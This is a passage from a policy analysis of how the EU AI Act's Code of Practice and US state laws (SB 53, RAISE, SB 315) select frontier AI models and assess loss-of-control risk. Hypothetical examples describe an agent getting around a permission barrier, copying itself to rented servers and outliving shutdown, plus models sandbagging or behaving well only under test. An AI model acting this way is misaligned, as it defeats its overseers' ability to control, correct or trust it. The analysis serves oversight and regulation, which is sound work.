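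The delay comes partly from disagreement about the threshold's purpose. The threshold should fall as efficiency improves if the aim is to select every model with a certain level of ability, but rise as the largest training runs grow if the aim is to select only the few most advanced models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second aim better because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues also choose the second aim and propose selecting the top 10 to 20 models, partly because a regulator can evaluate only so many models thoroughly.

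### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce real risks. Erben and colleagues answer five of her objections, two of which concern the link between compute and capability. The first is that smaller models often outperform larger ones. The second is that a count of training compute ignores improvements in data quality and optimisation, which can matter as much as scale. Erben and colleagues largely concede both points, but reply that the Commission can designate capable models below the threshold and should adjust the threshold as training methods improve.

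Hooker also objects that nobody has scientifically justified the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues answer that a threshold chosen to select the top 10 to 20 models would have a clear rationale, which is a good defence of their proposal but not of the current numbers. Hooker's objection that the rules don't explain how to count compute in newer model designs is now somewhat weaker in the EU, because the Commission published counting rules in 2025.

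Her last objection, that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete, has held up best. Erben and colleagues reply that a dedicated body should assess the threshold continually, and elsewhere they suggest formal reviews twice a year. But the power to update a threshold helps only if regulators use it, and the EU has not changed the one it adopted in 2024.

Transformer gives a different reason for keeping thresholds. Without one, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests on every new model, which would be a heavy burden on start-ups. Most of the thousands of tests would be on models that obviously posed no such danger. This is a strong argument against a rule with no filter, but a weaker one against a less burdensome filter that doesn't rely only on compute. None of these objections or replies deals with propensity.

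### Other ways to select models

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would be the simplest change, since the Commission already has the power to do it. Erben and colleagues also discuss a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The table applies these options to the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, treating Grok-3 as the largest run.

| Threshold | Models selected | Which ones |
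|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 | All |
| A tenth of Grok-3's compute, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only temporarily. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth. If Epoch AI's central projection is right, a 10^26 threshold will select more than the intended 10 to 20 models by the start of 2027. The higher threshold would also sooner miss models that reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, then after about 20 months a developer could match Grok-3 without being selected, compared with four years under the present threshold.

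A relative threshold would keep the number of models manageable for much longer. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 about 11 new notable models a year will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, while its median projection for the total above 10^26 FLOP is 235. But developers couldn't easily plan for a threshold that depends on their competitors. A company could also manipulate it by disclosing a very large training run, which would raise the threshold for everyone. A relative threshold also doesn't account for efficiency. In the table, it selects Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model from 2025 that Epoch AI puts at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would learn nothing more about propensities by moving the threshold in either of these ways, because it would still be measuring only compute.

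Capability tests would catch many of the models that a compute screen misses. If a distilled model scored as well as a large one, the rule would select both, and testers could also measure what a model can do with extra compute at run time. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and Erben and colleagues add that a developer could train or prompt it to underperform. They suggest combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks, which would make underperforming on purpose harder but testing more expensive. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for a capability-based option but concedes that benchmarks don't yet offer legal certainty, partly because models quickly reach the top scores.

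Legislators could avoid testing every model by combining compute and capability measures. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above a compute threshold as well as models with similar capabilities. A regulator could use cheap public benchmarks to look for capable models below the threshold and reserve expensive tests for those that score unusually well. This would probably close more of the gap left by efficiently trained models than any change to the compute threshold, but it wouldn't detect bad propensities. A model inclined to hide its abilities might score lower on the benchmarks and avoid selection.

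Other measures are less useful for identifying models that pose a loss-of-control risk. A limit on training cost would select nearly the same models as a compute threshold, but regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and adjust for falling chip prices. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre proposes counting a model's users. A user count could help identify models with a wide influence on society, but regulators can't count users before release, and an agent with a single user could still escape control.

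In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies based on how much they spend on AI research. Once a company spent enough, the law could cover all its models, including small distilled models, models that use a lot of compute at run time, and models it never puts on the market. The company couldn't avoid its duties by keeping one training run below a compute threshold. However, the law would have to define research spending and prevent companies from moving it to affiliates or reclassifying it. Covering every product of a large company could also require many needless assessments, unless the company could quickly rule out its weak models.

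Like training compute, research spending doesn't measure a model's propensities, but a rule that selects developers by research spending could lead to assessment of more changes in propensity. A large developer that fine-tuned one of its models on 10 million tokens would already be covered, and the law could require it to test the new version. The rule would still miss a small company that did the same to a downloaded model, because its research budget and training compute would both be too small for selection.

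## What the EU Code of Practice requires after selection

Every provider of a systemic-risk model has four duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that developing, releasing or using the model could create in the EU. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

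Article 55 is binding but short, and it doesn't mention loss of control. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but providers may use it to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested.

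Article 55 grants a presumption of compliance only to providers that meet a harmonised standard, and the Code's stated objectives note that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's overview, therefore seems to go too far in saying that adhering to the Code should give providers that presumption.

### Who signed and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Some of the smaller companies on the list may not have signed that chapter, because the Commission treats it as optional for providers that have no systemic-risk model and don't plan one.

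Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either.

A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55 doesn't define this phrase, so Meta could design its own process, but it would still have to evaluate its systemic-risk models and assess their risks. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents proving that a provider has done so. Non-signatories can also expect closer scrutiny and larger fines than signatories, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

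A signatory has accepted the Code's definition of loss of control and must analyse that risk for every systemic-risk model. A non-signatory could define loss of control more narrowly, or argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission would have to decide whether the argument was good enough.

### The definition and the sources of risk

The Code specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health. They can drop one of these other risks if their analysis shows that the model doesn't pose it, but they can't drop loss of control at this stage.

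The Code defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they could regain control later. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes this definition alongside a stricter one from the International AI Safety Report, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". Under the Code's definition, a signatory can't ignore a scenario merely because people would probably regain control, although a quick recovery would reduce the estimated severity.

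To help signatories find the causes of systemic risks, the Code lists capabilities, propensities and circumstances that may contribute to them. Many bear on loss of control:

| Source of risk | Items that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, planning over long periods, learning new tasks, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading oversight, copying or improving itself, automating AI research, using tools, attacking computer systems |
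| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent or values, using capabilities harmfully, disregarding legal duties, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems |
| Circumstances | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; little human oversight; weak protection against theft or leakage of the model |

The lists are open-ended, and a signatory doesn't have to run a separate test for each item. The European Commission says several of these items are the parts of the Code that deal with autonomous capabilities and agents, but describes its thinking on regulating agents as preliminary.

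### From a scenario to a decision

A signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the framework to the safety policies that some developers already publish.

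In an invented example of the assessment, a provider plans to release Model A, which companies will use as an agent to administer their servers. The Code requires the provider to develop scenarios for loss of control, but the provider decides how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. In one scenario, a permission barrier blocks the agent from finishing a task. The agent gets around the barrier, copies itself onto rented machines, and keeps running after engineers switch off the original.

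The provider then gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from published research, incident databases and interviews with experts. It evaluates the model, partly through open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. It also models the risk by working out the steps by which the scenario could happen, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

A simple estimate for Model A might be:

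expected escapes = blocked tasks × share in which the model tries to escape × share of attempts that succeed

If customers' agents hit such barriers in a million tasks a year, the model tries to escape in 0.1% of them, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the result is:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.1 escapes a year

The second factor depends mostly on propensity, and the third mostly on capability and the customer's defences. The Code doesn't require a calculation like this. A signatory may describe a risk as "moderate", or as unlikely but high-impact. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk unreliable, so a number could easily look more precise than the evidence allows. But a provider that describes a risk only in words may find it harder to notice that one factor has changed.

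Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework and adding a safety margin. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, for example by restricting access or adding safeguards, then assess the model again. It may also have to withhold the model or withdraw it from the market.

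The provider makes this decision without needing the AI Office's approval, but the Code requires it to assign responsibility for the risks inside the company. In one accepted arrangement, executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing the risks, and another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how they do it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these rules, concentrates on the division of responsibilities, on the grounds that this part of the rules most needs clarification.

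### Quality rules for evaluations

The evaluations in a full assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting, which requires, among other things, a large enough sample. If Model A tries to escape in 0.1% of blocked tasks, testers need about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt:

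1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the hardest of these to achieve for loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of its authors independently rated each study's validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated no study's external validity as high. Only two of the studies covered autonomous replication, the ability at issue in Model A's scenario, and their results pointed in opposite directions. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it can't show what current models would do, but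 using a newer model doesn't make an artificial test more realistic.

The review also suggests that researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties without acting irresponsibly. For example, the most realistic way to test whether a model would escape from a company's servers would be to give it a real opportunity to do so.

The Code's standard is easier to meet than the review's. A signatory may be able to show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied the tests are. It could therefore comply with the rule using a test that is weak by the review's standard. This is a sensible concession if better tests are impossible, but compliance with the quality rules doesn't by itself make the evidence strong.

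The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must minimise the chance that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They can give it more computing time or better tools, change the prompts, or fine-tune it. At a minimum, they must match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and use tools and software equivalent to those the provider expects customers to use with it.

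These methods suit capability tests better than propensity tests. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that the model would otherwise hide, but it can also change the propensity that testers are trying to measure. A skilled attacker's prompt may show that someone could make Model A escape, without showing how often it would try on its own. Tests that match the model's expected use reveal more about propensity, provided the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms "or otherwise" undermines oversight, so it arguably also covers a model that behaves well only while being tested. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for ruling out such behaviour.

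Testers need suitable expertise, staff and computing power, and adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Testers also need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but this is guidance rather than a fixed minimum, and a new propensity test could take longer. In most cases, independent external evaluators must also test the model.

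### Risk tiers based on capability

Signatories must divide loss of control into risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, they must define the tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For each risk with tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

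The provider of Model A might use three tiers. A model in the first can't copy itself to another server, a model in the second can do so if nobody is defending the server, and a model in the third can do so despite normal security. Suppose the third tier begins at a 50% success rate on a test, and Model A scores 42%. If the provider thinks better prompting could add 10 percentage points, it should treat the model as if it had reached the third tier. The Code doesn't set the size of the safety margin, but the margin has to account for possible underestimation of this kind, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that might fail.

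A good reason to base the tiers on capability is that a model can't lower its tier by behaving well only during tests. The provider must still plan safeguards for what the model can do. This works well if the safeguards at each tier would stop even a model that was trying to escape.

A provider might accept Model A with light monitoring partly because the model rarely tries to escape. Further training could then make attempts much more common without moving the model into a higher tier. The provider would still have to consider this propensity in its overall decision, which must take into account all the information from its risk analysis. But the change wouldn't automatically trigger the safeguards planned for the next tier.

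The JRC, the Commission's research centre, argues that assessments of systemic risk have to go beyond capabilities. It proposes a framework with two kinds of trigger, one based on capability and the other on safety benchmarks. The safety-benchmark trigger could catch a model like this one if a benchmark measured the propensity that changed. The JRC acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still in development, which is a reason to be cautious about making them mandatory in every tier.

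### Systemic risk and the most advanced models

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. A harm that comes entirely from a bad propensity, and would be just as serious in a weak model, doesn't easily fit this definition.

Loss of control fits better because it also requires strong capabilities. The definition can also cover propensities, which the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

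Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on how it compares with the most advanced models, but its ability to escape does not. For example, a model could be among the most advanced in 2027 and able to copy itself past ordinary defences. By 2029, newer models may be so much better that it no longer has high-impact capabilities, and its provider might persuade the Commission to remove it from the top tier. It could still get past the same defences. Security may have improved by then, but probably not on every server the model could reach.

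In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code recommended that the Commission's enforcement priorities make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This would keep the rules focused on a few providers, as the chairs intended. It would also give a non-signatory a stronger argument for leaving out a risk that older models already pose. The argument is weaker for a signatory because the Code names loss of control as a risk that signatories must analyse.

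### A retrained model with the same benchmark scores

The Code reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The provider must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have completed a full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code.

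The new model must meet three conditions for each risk to which the provider applies the exemption:

1. The provider doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference, including in propensities, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

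If the conditions are met, the provider doesn't have to use independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. The exemption can also remove the duty to update the Model Report every six months and publish a summary of it. The provider must still carry out its own assessment and justify the exemption in the Model Report.

Suppose Model A has completed the full assessment. Its provider retrains it with a reward for every finished task and no penalty for getting around permission barriers. The result is Model B:

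| Invented measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy benchmark | 62% | 62% |
| Cyberattack benchmark | 41% | 40% |
| AI research benchmark | 55% | 55% |
| Blocked tasks in which the model tries to escape | 0.1% | 2% |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Expected escapes in a million blocked tasks | 0.1 | 2 |

Model B is no more capable than Model A, but it would escape 20 times as often. It could meet the first condition because the scenario is the same and only its probability differs. It would meet the second if the provider used only the three capability benchmarks.

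If the provider has measured how often Model B tries to escape, it knows of a dangerous difference and can't use the exemption. If it hasn't, the outcome is less clear. It might run a quick test of 100 blocked tasks and see no escape attempts, which would happen with Model B about 13% of the time:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

The third condition offers some protection even then. The provider knows that it changed the reward, and the research on emergent misalignment gives it reason to suspect wider effects. The provider must also set a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the provider had grounds to expect a greater risk and should have investigated.

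However, the Code doesn't expressly require a provider to test a model's propensities before claiming the exemption. Even the general rule on evaluations calls for tests of capabilities, propensities, affordances (what a model's tools and surroundings allow it to do) "and/or effects", so a provider might think it can choose which of these to test. The better reading is that tests must suit the risk, so a provider that relies on a model's good behaviour should test that behaviour, but the Code would be clearer if it stated this.

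The second condition refers to "relevant" benchmarks without restricting them to capability, so a provider could include one that measures harmful choices, such as PropensityBench. A general score wouldn't be enough. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorts benchmark questions by the risk sources in the Code, and it counts a request for Python code to analyse data as a test of tool use but not of cyberattack ability. A model could answer thousands of such questions without revealing how it behaves when something blocks its task.

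Small errors could also accumulate over several generations. Once the provider has completed Model B's assessment and the AI Office has the Model Report, the Code appears to allow the provider to use Model B as the reference for Model C. A later model might differ only slightly from the one before it but considerably from Model A. If new evidence disqualifies a reference model, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

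### The Model Report and repeat assessments

In the Model Report, the provider explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and when that conclusion would no longer hold. The report describes the model's capabilities and propensities, the risk scenarios and estimates, the safeguards and the safety margin. It must contain all evaluation results that help in understanding the risks, and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to those of the fully elicited model. The provider must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

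For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples may miss rare behaviour. If Model B tried to escape in 2% of test runs, five random samples would have only about a 10% chance of including an attempt. The provider must therefore also include any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office requests them. The first requirement depends on the provider noticing the important runs.

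The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about evaluation results.

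A signatory has to assess a model again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Material changes in propensities are explicitly among these grounds. The main deadlines are:

| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release, although the AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one |
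| Deliberate change that undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as further training or new tools | Full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the changed version |
| Other evidence that undermines the case, such as a serious incident, a near miss or better test methods | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| Continued availability of one of the provider's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months |
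| Passage of time since release, or earlier doubts about the framework | Review of the framework and of whether the provider follows it | Every 12 months, or sooner if doubts arise |

The provider doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every identified risk.

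In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices after recent incidents.

If the provider released Model B as a new version of Model A, the rules on updates should require a full assessment before release, because the model's propensities have changed materially. To help the provider detect such changes, the Code requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points the provider chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. These evaluations don't have to meet the rules on validity, elicitation and testing time, so the provider could use a short automated test that misses the change that would have triggered the full assessment.

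## What California, New York and Illinois require after selection

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a model. Loss of control is one of those risks, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU duty to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art methods. The developer chooses how to test for loss of control, and arguably whether to test for it at all. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement with small changes.

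### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

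- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

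This definition leaves out many events that would count as loss of control under the EU Code, because SB 53 also requires that the model's escape threaten very large-scale harm. If the server agent from the earlier example copied itself into the systems of 12 companies and caused $100 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.2 billion. That would meet the $1 billion test only if the 12 intrusions were a single incident, and the law has no rule for counting incidents.

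The word "evading" may narrow the definition further. If a company gradually handed its decisions to a model until nobody could take them back, people would have lost control without the model evading anyone. But the cyberattack branch covers some escapes without proof of evasion, such as an unsupervised agent breaking into other companies' machines.

SB 53 also sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, so two developers with the same test results could reasonably disagree about whether their models pose a catastrophic risk.

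### What the developer must publish

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. Setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
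5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. Protecting the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models against theft and tampering
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

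The second item mentions only capabilities. A developer could set a threshold for its models' ability to escape without ever measuring how often they try. The tenth item comes closer to covering propensity, because circumventing oversight is a behavior, but it applies only to internal use.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts in the report, and a large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

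The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Because of the sixth item, the developer also helps decide when it has to report. For example, Model B tries to escape far more often than Model A but has almost the same benchmark scores. A Californian developer whose framework judged modifications by those scores alone might release Model B without a new transparency report.

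### Whether SB 53 requires an assessment

Shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the weaker of two possible readings of these duties. It wrote in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply by disclosing that it doesn't assess loss of control.

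The text also supports a stricter reading. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and the developer must both publish and implement them. The definition of catastrophic risk includes model evasion, so a document with no protocol for assessing evasion is arguably not a complete framework, and the state could treat it as a violation.

The stricter reading is better because it gives the definition some effect. But it adds little protection, since even a very poor protocol would qualify. SB 53 probably requires a large developer to assess loss of control in some way, but leaves the quality of the assessment almost entirely to the developer.

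### A standard that the developer writes for itself

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. If a developer promises 3,000 test runs in its framework and does only 2,000, it has broken the law, even though the law doesn't mention a number of runs. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for large developers the ban extends to what they say about their compliance with the framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

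The developer can also change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification, which the state has no power to reject.

Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois version of this arrangement to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. The comparison also fits California, but it shows a weakness in relying on disclosure to address loss of control. An investor who reads about a risk can decide not to buy the shares, but an escaped model may damage the systems of people who have never used it or heard of its developer.

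Developers also have a reason to be vague, because it lowers their legal risk. A company that promises 3,000 test runs can be caught doing 2,000, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to catch. Competition for customers and staff may encourage more detail, since a detailed framework looks more serious.

OpenAI's framework led to a dispute of this kind within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with this rating, meant to prevent behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

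OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in testing, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

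The legal dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI complied with its framework if its own reading was right and broke it if the Midas Project's was, regardless of whether the model was harmful or the extra safeguards would have been wise. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for frameworks would discourage vagueness, but SB 53 doesn't contain one.

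### A weak test that the developer passes

Suppose a large frontier developer wants to release Model B in California. Its framework contains one test for misalignment. Staff give the model 20 tasks in which a permission barrier blocks the way, and the model passes if it tries to escape in no more than one of them. Model B tries to escape in 2% of such tasks, so its chance of passing is:

0.98^20 + 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19 ≈ 0.94

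Even a model that tried to escape in 10% of blocked tasks would pass the test 39% of the time. The developer runs the test, Model B passes, and the transparency report accurately describes the test and the result. The table shows what California could object to in this case and in some variations.

| What the developer does | Could California object under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Runs the 20-task test and reports it accurately | Probably not, because the law sets no minimum quality for a test |
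| Runs only 10 of the 20 tasks | Yes, because the developer has broken its framework |
| Releases a model that failed, after promising to hold such models back | Yes, for the same reason |
| Releases a model that failed, having promised nothing about failures | Probably not, if the framework describes some approach to mitigation |
| Claims that the test proves the model can't escape | Probably, because the claim is misleading and hard to defend as reasonable |
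| Replaces the test with an easier one, and publishes the change and a justification in time | Probably not |

The case is harder if the developer knows more than its official test shows. Suppose its researchers ran another 3,000 tasks for a separate project and saw about 60 escape attempts. The transparency report has to summarise assessments made under the framework, and these runs weren't part of one. If the developer claimed that the risk was low, the Attorney General could call the claim misleading, and the 60 attempts would make good faith difficult to prove. If the developer reported only the 20-task result and drew no conclusion, the state's case would be weaker.

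In the EU, the AI Office could object to the 20-task test itself, because Article 55 requires a state-of-the-art evaluation regardless of what the provider promises in its framework.

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so someone harmed by an escaped model might sue the developer for negligence and use the published test as evidence. That gives the developer some reason to write a better test. But the suit would come after the harm, and that person would have to show that a better test would have prevented it.

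### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that version required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York could probably have objected to the 20-task test under that version. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the later changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

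The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, covers the same ten topics, and requires a transparency report with the same contents. It differs from California's law in two ways that affect the assessment.

In New York, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording is harder to satisfy with a page of general principles, and "handles" suggests that the developer must describe what it actually does. A developer could still comply by describing the 20-task test in detail.

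New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could probably specify how much detail a framework needs, for instance by requiring developers to publish the number of runs and the conditions for passing a test. Its authority to require a minimum number of runs is much less certain, because the examples in the Act all concern information.

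In Illinois, SB 315 repeats California's ten topics and uses the same verb, "approaches". Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make model claims easier to verify, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. Researchers could use these files to compare many developers' results automatically, but only if the developers ran comparable tests and reported them in comparable terms, and the law requires neither.

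SB 315 requires a transparency report from January 2027. The report must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until January 2028. The gap should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

Illinois mainly adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor examines compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties, so it could discover that the developer had run only 10 of the 20 tasks. If 20 tasks were too few, the auditor could mention the problem but would have no clear basis for finding a violation on that ground alone.

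New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and keep it current. The items the laws list, such as owners and contact details, are about the company, so the statement adds nothing to the assessment of a model.

### The argument for disclosure

The main argument for letting developers write their own standards is that nobody yet knows what a good standard would be. In the review of 19 loss-of-control studies discussed earlier, the raters gave none a high score for external validity. If a legislature had written one of those tests into law in 2025, the test would have been weak, and models might since have learned to recognise it. A developer can replace an outdated test in a few days, whereas California's Legislature would have to pass another bill.

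Before SB 53, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess models before deployment and take reasonable measures against critical harm, and it would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, Newsom wrote that adaptability was critical for a technology "still in its infancy" and that regulation must rest on evidence. He also called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, so he was arguing for more than disclosure.

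The working group that Newsom then appointed made that argument more directly in its 2025 report. It reasoned that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, and that publishing this information would help policymakers and outside experts understand the evidence. The group compared the situation to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. On this view, disclosure is partly a way to collect the knowledge that later standards would need.

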